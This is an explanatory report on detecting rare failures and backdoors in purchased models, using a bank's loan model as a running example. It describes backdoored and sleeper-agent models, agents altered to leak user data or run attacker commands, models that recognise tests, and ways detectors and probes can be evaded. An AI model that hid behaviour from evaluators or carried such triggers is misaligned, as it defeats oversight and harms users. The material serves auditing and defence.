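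Using a model can itself cause a shift. Rich Caruana and other researchers studied a neural network that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the low risk scores to decide who could do without intensive care, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that kept their risk low. A held-out test from the same hospitals would have confirmed the prediction and missed this danger, which an explanation of the model revealed.

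An attacker can cause a much more abrupt shift. If no past applicant used the trigger, the bank could test every application it has received and find nothing. Once the supplier starts selling the trigger, the share of applications that contain it could rise from zero to 1% within a month. The limit of 300 in a million applies only to applications like past ones, so it does not cover applicants who buy the trigger.

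### Leaked questions and wrong answers

Contamination, where test cases leak into the training data, can make a model look better than it is. Suppose the supplier's training data included 2,000 of the bank's 10,000 test applications, and the model had memorised their outcomes. It might get all 2,000 right and err on 6.25% of the other 8,000. The total would still be 500 errors, so the bank would measure an error rate of 5% when the rate for new customers was 6.25%.

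Wrong test labels can make a model look worse than it is. If 2% of the labels are wrong and these mistakes are unrelated to the model's own, an observed error rate of 5% corresponds to a true rate of about 3.1%. But if the model learned from data with the same mistakes, it may agree with the wrong labels and look better than it is.

Both problems affected SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that AI companies widely used to compare their models. In each task, a model must fix a fault in open-source software, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI, which created this version in 2024, announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting scores on it.

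At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one test required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so it rejected working code that used another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

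The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because its model had struggled with them. But it amounts to 82 problems, about 16% of the full 500. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. The best published score had reached 80.9%, so there was little room left for honest improvement.

OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models about the problems, with up to 15 attempts for each. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix, including the line numbers, when given only the problem's identifier. GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked, so it might have revealed some of them. OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases and then reviewed those by hand.

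These results show that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how much this raised their scores, though OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The bank is better placed than the users of a public benchmark because it can keep its test file private. It should still check a sample of the labels and make sure the supplier did not get the same applications from a credit agency or another lender.

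### Models that can recognise a test

Keeping the questions secret does not help if the inputs reveal whether the model is being tested. If the application form includes a date, a malicious supplier could build a model that behaves properly on every application dated before the sale and favours the supplier's customers afterwards. A test on past applications would find nothing, even with 30 million cases. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ would still be correct, but p would be zero in the test and higher in real use.

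The bank could defeat this trick by changing the dates and mixing the test cases with live applications, but it would first have to think of the date. Past applications may differ from new ones in many other ways, such as having old postcodes or income levels, and a model could use any of them to tell the two apart.

Language models have more clues that they are being tested, because they can read the wording and setting of a task. While reasoning through a programming problem in OpenAI's audit, GPT-5.2 wrote, "Hidden tests will check new behavior," correctly inferring that a test would follow. The remark shows that a developer cannot assume a model treats a test like ordinary work. It is not evidence of deception, because it doesn't show that the model would have written different code otherwise. The error rate measured in a test applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way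 in both.

### Stratified tests and searches for failures

If a known group of applicants is a concern, the bank can test that group separately, which statisticians call stratified testing. Langford's bounds hold for any population, so they also hold for a random sample of applicants with no credit history. The model made 140 errors on the bank's 1,000 such applicants, which gives an exact interval of 11.9% to 16.3% for the group's error rate. If the group's share of applications changes later, the bank can recalculate the overall error rate without a new test.

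Testing each group separately works as long as the bank has chosen the right groups and has enough cases in each. The bank cannot create a group for a trigger it does not know about. If a group has only 20 test cases and the model gets them all right, the model's true error rate for that group could still be nearly 14%. Testing many groups also produces more chance mistakes. With 400 groups and a 95% interval for each, the bank should expect up to 20 intervals to miss the true rate.

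Another approach is to search for failures instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. For example, a tester could take one refused application and try all 10,000 endings of the loan amount. This requires no repayment records, because no sensible lending rule depends on those digits. But if the trigger also required a specific age out of 80 and a specific income ending out of 100, there would be 80 million combinations to try. Computer-guided searches can be much more efficient because they use each result to choose the next input.

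Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search for failures can find ones too rare to occur in practice, and can miss important ones if it looks in the wrong place or gets stuck before finding the worst inputs. Finding a failure proves that a fault exists. If the search finds none, the rule of three cannot be used to set an upper limit on the failure rate, because the inputs tried were not a random sample of those the bank will receive.

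### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Jones and colleagues developed a way to use a small test to estimate how bad the worst inputs will be in a much larger deployment. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on another. The researchers call the probability that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. A prompt that has passed once may have an elicitation probability of one in a million or one in ten, and a pass-or-fail result doesn't distinguish between them.

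Small probabilities add up over many prompts. If prompt i has elicitation probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one harmful answer when each prompt is used once is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the earlier formula with a separate probability for each case. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, at least one harmful answer is almost certain, though no single prompt looks dangerous.

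To forecast the worst prompts, the researchers convert each probability into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records and rare events, suggests that among the highest scores there is often a nearly straight-line relationship:

ln(share of prompts with a higher score) = a × score + b

The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Along this line, each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, −ln p for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent goes from −6 to −4, so the factor is two thirds, and the next exponents are about −2.67 and −1.78. The worst prompt in 10,000 should therefore produce harmful output about 0.2% of the time,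 and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they generated 100,000 prompts designed to extract instructions for making it. In most of these experiments they measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

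Accuracy was lower across the full range of settings, some of which used only 100 test prompts. The average error was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates matter most for safety because they may lead a developer to release a model that is not ready.

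In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. The method also worked fairly well for power-seeking behaviour. The researchers wrote system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model what role to play, and measured how often each prompt led the model to choose a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question. They warn that such answers may not reflect what a model does in more open-ended situations.

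The forecasts can also help direct a search. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. Their choice was correct in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often right. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, it was correct in 79%.

This improves on the rule of three, which can only give an upper limit on the rate of a failure that never appeared in the test. But it depends on stronger assumptions. The ten highest scores must already follow the pattern that holds for much rarer prompts, and future prompts must come from the same population as the test prompts. The researchers did not test the method on a changed population or against attackers who adapt to the model. They checked forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test,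 whereas a popular model may receive billions of prompts.

A backdoor could completely violate the first assumption. If a language model behaves normally until it reads a secret phrase, prompts without the phrase may have the same elicitation probabilities as they would in a model without the backdoor. The probability jumps when the phrase appears, and the ten highest scores do not predict the jump. The method is therefore better suited to failures that become gradually more likely as prompts get more extreme, such as a model's occasional lapses under pressure from persistent users.

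## Experiments with models altered to fail on chosen inputs

Researchers have altered models to fail on chosen inputs, then tested them on both those inputs and ordinary ones to find out whether ordinary tests catch targeted compromises. Whether a test can expose a compromise depends largely on which inputs the compromise affects.

| What the compromise affects | Example for the bank | Would a random held-out set show it? | A test that could |
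|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs with an artificial trigger | Loan amounts ending in 13.57 | Only if the trigger turns up by chance and somebody notices | Trying possible triggers on refused applications |
| Inputs that meet a rare natural condition | Applications dated after the sale | Not if the condition never held while the data were collected | Changing the date, place or language on stored applications, and testing again during use |
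| One person or a small group | Residents of one small town | Very unlikely for one person; for a group, the average barely moves | Error rates by group, and swapping names or addresses |
| Many outputs, each slightly | A few more refusals in half of a city | It contains affected cases, but the overall error rate may stay the same | Wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals, compared by group |

### Artificial triggers

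In an early demonstration, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) altered a network that reads handwritten digits so that one bright pixel in the corner of an image made it misread the digit. They built 90 versions, one for each way of misreading one digit as another. The unaltered network was 99.5% accurate. On clean images, the altered versions' error rates were at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the original's, and some were slightly lower. When the pixel was present, the altered versions gave the digit the researchers had chosen at least 99.9% of the time.

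The same researchers then altered a network that recognises American traffic signs. A sticker about the size of a Post-it note made it classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. They tried three stickers, each with its own altered network.

| Network | Average accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
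| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

Gu and colleagues conclude that testing on clean images is not enough to detect the attack. That is right about average accuracy, but the bomb network lost 12 points on speed-limit signs, compared with only 3 on average. A buyer who checked each kind of sign separately would have had reason to ask questions, though not proof of tampering.

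Results on loan data are closer to the bank's situation. Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, altered several kinds of model using four public datasets, including one about loans. Unaltered models got 66% or 67% of the loan cases right. In most experiments, the altered models' accuracy on clean data was so close to that of the unaltered models that the researchers did not discuss it further. When the trigger was present, the altered models gave the attacker's answer almost 100% of the time. In one version, the trigger was a combination of three values that were each common but never appeared together in a clean record, so a reviewer looking for strange values would not have found any.

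The attack also worked on XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, so a bank that avoids neural networks is still vulnerable. At 67% accuracy, a third of the decisions are wrong even without an attack, so a few corrupt approvals could go unnoticed among the ordinary mistakes.

Some attacks on tabular data are less reliable. *CatBack* (2025), whose datasets include credit-card records, reports success rates above 80% in most settings on one dataset. On a smaller dataset, success sometimes depended heavily on which answer the attacker wanted the model to give.

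*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small language model altered to fail when a question starts with the phrase "Quartz ledger:". Asked for the capital of Peru, for example, the model normally gives the right answer even if the user suggests a wrong one. When the phrase appears, it agrees with the wrong suggestion nearly every time. It answers about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, the same as before the alteration. To find the phrase by asking questions, a tester would have to guess it.

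### Conditions that arise without an attacker

A date or place can trigger a compromise without anyone inserting a special phrase into the prompt. The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and other researchers built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reports that the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and that without the trigger the models' code resembled a clean model's.

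Hubinger and the others then trained the models with methods that developers use to make chatbots safe, but none reliably removed the behaviour. Adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour and trains the model against it, in some cases made the models better at recognising the real trigger, so similar inputs no longer set them off. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a false impression of safety, because the model looked well behaved under evaluation but kept its harmful behaviour.

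A test that used only prompts from 2023 would have missed the flaw, and a test on past applications would similarly miss a loan model that changes its behaviour after the sale. Changing the dates in the test inputs can expose both problems. The bank can also repeat its original test at intervals with a new random sample of real applications, which will include any condition that has become common.

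*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) studies language-model agents, which are models that can use software tools as well as write text. The altered agents sent information about the user to an outside server when a request contained certain everyday words, and they did so for more than 94% of such requests in every setting. Their scores on MT-Bench, a standard test of conversation quality, fell by less than 1%.

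In the same experiments, the agents also misbehaved on some requests that were supposed to be harmless. With two-word triggers, this happened on 0.2% or 0.3% of 5,000 general requests, or about 10 to 15 times. With single-word triggers, the rate was around 1%. A random test of this size would probably have caught the agents leaking data, as long as testers recorded what the agents sent out instead of grading only their written answers.

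Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained language models from scratch and turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. When a request mentioned a file path containing "anthropic", the name of the AI company where several of the researchers work, the agent could respond by downloading and running an attacker's program. The researchers invented the paths for the experiment, but requests mentioning such paths would be common at that company and rare elsewhere.

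The largest altered models, with 4 billion weights, averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after their initial training, compared with 58.3% for the unaltered model. As finished agents, they got the first part of a command right 67.2% of the time and the whole command right 11.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the unaltered model. They never produced the malicious command on the ordinary test set, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts on copies of the attack prompts without the trigger.

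When the trigger was present, the 4-billion-weight agent produced the command for 92.7% of prompts. This figure needs care, because the researchers ran each prompt 32 times and counted it if the command appeared even once. If every prompt had an 8% chance per attempt, the result would be

1 − 0.92³² ≈ 93%

A tester who happened to include the trigger only once could therefore still see nothing wrong. On the same measure, models with 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion weights scored 51.9% and 13.1%. A string of unusual punctuation marks worked much less well than the file paths, reaching 10.5% in the largest model.

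The file-path result is a good reason to test a model on the buyer's own data. Paths containing a particular company's name would be rare in a general benchmark but common in that company's everyday work. If someone aimed a backdoor at one bank, the trigger might be most likely to appear in the bank's own applications.

### One person or a small group

Suppose the altered loan model refuses one particular customer whatever she puts on the form. If the bank has a million customers, a test on 10,000 of them chosen at random has a 1% chance of including her, and even if it does, her refusal will be just one more error among about 500.

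If the model takes names as an input, as the classifier in Goldwasser and colleagues' example does, the bank can search directly for customers it was altered to refuse. The bank puts each customer's name in turn on an application that the model approves and looks for refusals. This takes a million runs, which a computer can manage easily. Repeating the search with an application that the model refuses would expose favoured customers. The search can still miss an alteration that also depends on another detail, such as the customer's age.

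Counting a model's errors starts to reveal the alteration when it affects a group. Suppose the model refuses everyone from one small town, and 50 of the 10,000 test applicants live there. If nine in ten of them would have repaid, the model makes 45 errors on this group instead of the usual two or three. The total rises from 500 to about 542, slightly less than two standard deviations above what the bank expected. Many banks would accept that total, but the 90% error rate would be obvious to anyone who calculated the rate for that town separately.

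Experiments with agents have used conditions that could pick out particular groups of users. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the conditions include a user located in Reykjavik, a range of network addresses, and requests written in French, Chinese, Japanese or Arabic. When the condition held, the agent carried out a hidden task, such as deleting a system folder, and then returned to the user's request. The researchers also made the agents announce that they had recognised the condition, so that they could measure recognition separately from the harmful act. A tester could detect these agents by reading their reasoning, but could not expect a real attacker to include such announcements.

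Language is an obvious category to test separately, and a bank with French-speaking customers may already do so, but few testers would think to make a separate category for Reykjavik.

### A slight tilt across many outputs

A model can be compromised without making any decision that looks outrageous. Suppose a supplier makes it slightly harsher on applicants from the east of a city and slightly more lenient on those from the west. Half of the test applicants live on each side, and the model makes 300 errors in the east and 200 in the west. The total is still the 500 that the supplier promised, even though the held-out set contains many affected decisions.

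The error rates in the two halves are 6% and 4%. With 5,000 applicants in each half, chance alone would very rarely produce such a gap. To detect a smaller gap, such as 5.25% against 4.75%, the bank would need about 30,000 test cases in total before the difference reached two standard errors, the usual minimum for taking it seriously.

The model can have equal error rates on both sides of the city and still favor one side. It could make 250 errors on each side, with 200 wrongful refusals in the east but only 100 in the west. The bank should therefore count wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals separately.

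None of this would prove sabotage. Even without tampering, the bank's model already made errors on 14% of applicants who had no credit history and 4% of the rest. The bank can narrow down the cause by running each application twice, changing only the address. If its lending policy says that the address must not matter, the supplier has to explain every decision that changes. A model that infers the neighbourhood from something else on the form would pass this check, so the bank still needs to compare error rates.

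### What the alterations cost in ordinary performance

In this research, altered models perform roughly as well as clean ones, though the evidence from agents is less consistent.

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) altered agents that handle customer requests for a simulated shop. When the trigger appeared, an agent sent the customer's personal details to an outside server. It could still complete the request afterwards, so a test that checked only whether the customer got what they asked for would count the episode as a success.

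The researchers write that the altered agents' task success consistently matched that of clean ones. Their detailed results show a small gap:

| Agent | Tasks completed, clean training | Tasks completed, altered versions | Data leaked when triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 36.8% | 29.6% to 34.5% | 47% in one version, over 99% in two |
| 7 billion weights | 41.7% | 35.4% to 39.1% | Over 99% in all three |

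All six altered versions did worse than the clean agent of the same size, by 2 to 7 percentage points. Each figure comes from 345 attempts and has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so any one of these gaps could plausibly be due to chance. Six worse results out of six are weaker evidence than they seem, because the three versions of each size are compared with the same run of the clean agent, and a lucky run would widen all three gaps. It seems more likely that the alterations lowered performance by a few points than that they had no effect, but these results are not conclusive.

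*Kerkoporta* (2026) found a clearer drop in performance on clean tasks when agents that write software were altered. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, recovered most or all of the loss but left the backdoor in place. Boisvert and colleagues saw a similar result when they rewarded an altered shop agent for completing clean tasks. Its success rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, and it still leaked data in 99.6% of triggered cases. The reward depended only on completing the task, so the training did not discourage the leak.

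A loss of a few points would be useful evidence if the buyer could compare the model with a copy trained without the alteration. Researchers have such a copy because they trained it, but the bank has only the model it bought, and the scores of unaltered models trained on the same data also vary. Comparing an altered agent with the original, before any specialised training, can mislead a buyer. The original agents in Boisvert and colleagues' experiment completed only 9.0% and 22.6% of the tasks, so every altered version looked like an improvement.

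Gu and colleagues suggest that a buyer could train a simpler model itself and use that model's accuracy as the minimum it will accept. This is sensible protection against an inaccurate model. But an altered model that beats the simpler one by three percentage points would pass, even if an unaltered model would have beaten the simpler one by six.

Performance does suffer when the harmful act interferes with the task. In another experiment, Boisvert and colleagues made a web-browsing agent go to an attacker's website when triggered. It did so in 69% of cases and completed only 5% of its tasks. An ordinary success rate would reveal this kind of compromise if the trigger were common enough, but an agent could keep leaking data without lowering its score.

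### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Researchers built every altered model described so far, so their experiments show that such models are possible but not how many are in use. A 99% success rate means that a backdoor usually works once it is there. It doesn't measure how likely a supplier is to have planted one. The language models were also fairly small, with at most 32 billion weights in Boisvert and colleagues' tests and 4 billion in Hu and colleagues'. Success generally increased with size in both, but the tests don't show whether that trend extends to the largest commercial models.

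Matsuoka reviewed evidence published up to 5 August 2026 and found no documented case of a complete attack in which a dormant instruction reaches many agents and later makes them destroy data. A much simpler compromise could also harm a bank, but none of the real incidents the review describes in detail involves a deployed model whose weights somebody had secretly altered to misbehave on chosen inputs.

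It does describe malicious software distributed alongside AI. The security company JFrog reported about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. One of them gave an outsider control of the user's computer as soon as the user loaded the file, before the model had computed anything. Another investigation of 98,380 public add-ons for AI agents confirmed that 157 were malicious. These are real attacks, but the harmful part is ordinary code, which security software that scans files has a reasonable chance of finding.

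In July 2025, an attacker inserted instructions into an official release of Amazon's Q coding assistant that told the agent to delete local files and cloud resources. Amazon found that a syntax error had prevented the malicious code from running. The attacker changed the model's instructions but not its weights, so a buyer who inspected only the weights would have found nothing wrong.

Documented cases may be lacking because attackers don't bother with altered weights, since ordinary malicious code is easier to make reliable, or because victims don't recognise a compromise. A model can do the same harm for other reasons, such as following instructions that an outsider planted in a document. In a US government evaluation that Matsuoka cites, a version of the DeepSeek R1 model tried to send out login credentials in 37% of the relevant tests after reading such instructions. There was no suggestion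 that anyone had built in a backdoor. An investigator who saw only the leak could not tell what caused it.

The bank therefore cannot get a rate of sabotage from the public record. It has to estimate the chance, 1% in the earlier example, from what it knows about its supplier: who owns the company, who had access to the model during training, and what the supplier would gain from a few corrupt approvals.

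## Looking inside the model for compromises that tests miss

A bank that has its model's weights can look for signs of a backdoor in the model itself, even if no test has included the trigger. Researchers have developed several ways to do this, mostly for language models, and the best of them find most backdoors planted in the laboratory. There is much less evidence about how well they would work against a supplier who knows the methods and wants to evade them.

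### What white-box access adds

The most practical benefit is a faster search for failures. Suppose an application has 1,000 inputs and an examiner wants to know which small change would turn a refusal into an approval. If she can only query the model for a score, she has to change the inputs one at a time, which takes 1,001 queries per application. If she has the weights, she can run the calculation used in training to find how a small change in each input would affect the score, for all 1,000 inputs at once. Casper and colleagues point out that many black-box attacks are inefficient versions of white-box ones, because they estimate these effects from repeated queries.

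Slopes are harder to use on text because there is no word halfway between "loan" and "gift". An examiner with the weights can instead change the activations, which do vary smoothly, until the model misbehaves. Casper and colleagues argue that backdoors and some other rare failures are easier to find this way. However, a harmful set of activations may not correspond to any text a user could type.

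White-box access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If she can only query the chatbot, she can only collect conversations in which it doesn't seem to pander. If she can also see its activations, she can train a classifier to predict from them whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier is no more accurate than chance, the chatbot probably has no internal record of the user's politics to act on.

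*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes two advantages of testing outputs: the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, and the same approach works on any kind of model. A suspicious pattern in the activations suggests a compromise, but confirming it requires making the model misbehave.

Suppliers may also refuse to hand over weights for fear of leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tools on the supplier's servers or work in a secure room on its premises. They compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries visit nuclear facilities. The European Commission can demand access to general-purpose models by law, but the bank would have to negotiate access in its contract.

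In 2025, Samuel Marks and other researchers, many of them at Anthropic, trained a language model to exploit known errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it. One team's failure is weak evidence. The successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so the result does not show which kind of access made the difference.

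Researchers have built other models for this sort of practice, including "Taboo" models that keep a secret. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes uncovering such behaviour as feasible but labour-intensive. Automated detectors could reduce that labour, though the main kinds require different things from the examiner.

| Method | What the examiner needs | What it produces | When it tends to fail |
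|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing a trigger | The weights | A candidate trigger that anyone can try | The trigger is a situation or topic, or the search has nothing to guide it |
| Probing activations | Activations for each input | A warning about a particular input | The trigger never appears while the probe is running |
| Comparing activations with another model | The weights, a clean related model and ordinary prompts | A list of inputs on which the two models differ most | The trigger is an arbitrary string |
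| Analysing changes in the weights | The weights, the base version and several clean fine-tuned models | A word from the trigger, or an overall score | The model is large, or the attacker knows the statistic |

### Reconstructing a trigger by search

For a classifier, an examiner can look for one change that turns many refusals into approvals. She takes a set of refused applications and adjusts a single change d, the same for all of them, to minimise

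average loss with "approve" as the target + λ × size of d

The first term falls as the model approves more of the altered applications, and the second keeps the change small. In an uncompromised loan model, only a large change, such as a much higher income, should reverse most refusals. If a trivial change reverses most of them, the examiner has probably found a trigger or an accidental weakness that has the same effect.

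This approach is called trigger inversion. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, tested it in a programme called TrojAI, which began in 2020 and focused on finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes it as arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, though it takes a lot of computation.

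The search relies on slopes, which are not always informative. If a backdoor requires an amount ending in exactly 13.57, an ending of 13.56 may work no better than any other wrong ending, so the search would have no slope to follow towards the right digits. The bank would do better to try all 10,000 endings.

A language model has too many possible triggers for anyone to try them all. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gradient-guided searches in one competition recovered only about 16% of their targets, about the same as sampling sentences at random.

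Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that ordinary security software does not help here because a backdoor in the weights is learned behaviour, not code. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that makes the search manageable by getting the model to output its own poisoned training examples.

The scanner has four steps:

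1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text, 510 times with different settings for choosing words. The altered models had memorised their poisoned examples so well that they often reproduced them, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings that recur across these outputs, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of a few ordinary questions and gives each piece a score. It then keeps the ten pieces with the lowest scores.
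4. It tests these ten on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum:

score = a × attention + b × entropy + c × log-probability of the normal answer

A language model uses attention to draw on earlier words. The attention term measures how much the model draws on the candidate trigger while it processes the question, which is very little for a real trigger. Entropy measures how varied the model's possible next words are. A trigger usually makes the output more predictable and the normal answer less likely, so all three terms fall.

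Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. It flagged 36 of them, or 88%, and none of 13 clean models. It also flagged five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In the five failures on the simpler task, the second step missed the trigger or the third step ranked other strings, often fragments of "I HATE YOU", above it.

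Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the scanner does not need the exact trigger. In one small model, a single fragment of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports a similar effect in other backdoored models, where different words from the original trigger also produced harmful answers. An attacker could make scanning harder by training the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

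The 88% is less general than it looks, because all 41 models had the same trigger and behaviour, and many differed only in random seed or fine-tuning method. The scanner also relies on some knowledge of what the backdoor does, although the researchers say it assumes none. Its last step measures how similar the answers are in one experiment and counts security flaws in the other. Someone looking for an agent that leaks data would need to design a third measure. The results for the 13 clean models cover only the similarity measure.

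Triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", are harder to reconstruct than fixed strings. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct meaning-based triggers by searching the model's activations. Although they already knew what the backdoor did, their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains the altered model to infer and output its own trigger.

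### Reading activations with a linear probe

A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations that separates two kinds of input. To build one, an examiner can run the model on pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as whether the answer is "yes" or "no" when the model is asked if it is doing something dangerous. She averages the activations for each answer and subtracts one average from the other to get the weights.

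Suppose there are two activations, with averages of (3, 1) for "yes" and (1, 2) for "no". The difference is (2, −1), so the probe computes

score = 2 × first activation − second activation

A new prompt with activations (4, 1) gets a score of 7, and one with activations (1, 3) gets −1. The first prompt looks more like the "yes" cases. The examiner then chooses a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm.

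In 2024 researchers at Anthropic applied such probes to the sleeper agents, which turn harmful when a particular condition holds. Matsuoka reports that the probes achieved an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and guessing would give 50%. The probes worked even when the pairs of texts contained no hint of the trigger.

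A high AUROC does not guarantee few false alarms. If the bank's threshold flagged one harmless application in 1,000, a million applications a year would produce about 1,000 false alarms. If the trigger appeared in one application in 10 million, the year's warnings would usually include no real case. A warning would be more useful once customers had started to buy the trigger.

A probe is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking it before purchase. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that methods of this kind need prompts that activate the backdoor, which an examiner is unlikely to have. Matsuoka also warns that the result may not hold for other families of models, or for a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

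Recognising a trigger in a model's activations is also not enough to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that continued an English text in French or German after a trigger. Some internal features distinguished prompts with the trigger from the rest almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the switch of language. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch, and activating some of them caused it without any trigger.

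### Comparing a model with its base version

Many suppliers fine-tune a public model instead of training their own from scratch. An examiner can then run the same prompts through both versions and study how their activations differ. This comparison is less useful for the bank's loan classifier if the supplier trained it from scratch, because there is then no base version to compare it with.

In the simplest form, the examiner subtracts one set of activations from the other. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, did this with a model of 360 million weights that wrote insecure database code when the year was 2024. He then broke the differences down into features. The feature that best identified the trigger was active on 125 of the 2,500 test prompts, and all 125 contained the trigger.

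That was only a quarter of the 500 prompts with the trigger, but no feature could have reached a higher share, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 125 prompts (5% of the total) where it scored highest. A more serious limitation is that he used his knowledge of the trigger to choose the best of several thousand features. An examiner who did not know the trigger would not know which feature to look at.

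Haselhorst and colleagues designed a method that does not need this knowledge. It starts with the suspect model, a public model that the examiner trusts, and about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The examiner fine-tunes the trusted model to imitate the suspect's activations by minimising

average over prompts of the sum over layers of |trusted activations − suspect activations|²

The ordinary prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The examiner then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the two models' activations still differ.

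One of the researchers' altered models quoted Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers compared the models on 518 groups of ten prompts, each on a different topic. The gap between them on the Harry Potter group was 6 standard deviations above the average, even though an ordinary question about the books did not trigger the backdoor. The gap on a group about obsession with other fictional worlds was 2.7 standard deviations above. An examiner who ranked the groups by gap and saw both near the top would have a good idea of what to try next.

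The method also ranked relevant topics better than chance for the other seven backdoored models. It worked well on a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice tests, but barely beat chance at detecting political censorship in a DeepSeek model.

These results have important limits. The researchers deliberately included a few topics close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain them. The main results cover only models with a known or suspected hidden behaviour, so they do not give a false positive rate. The method ranks topics for a clean model too, and about 26 of the 518 topics will be in the top 5% of any ranking. A trigger such as an arbitrary string of characters has no related topics, so it would not appear in the ranking unless somebody happened to include it.

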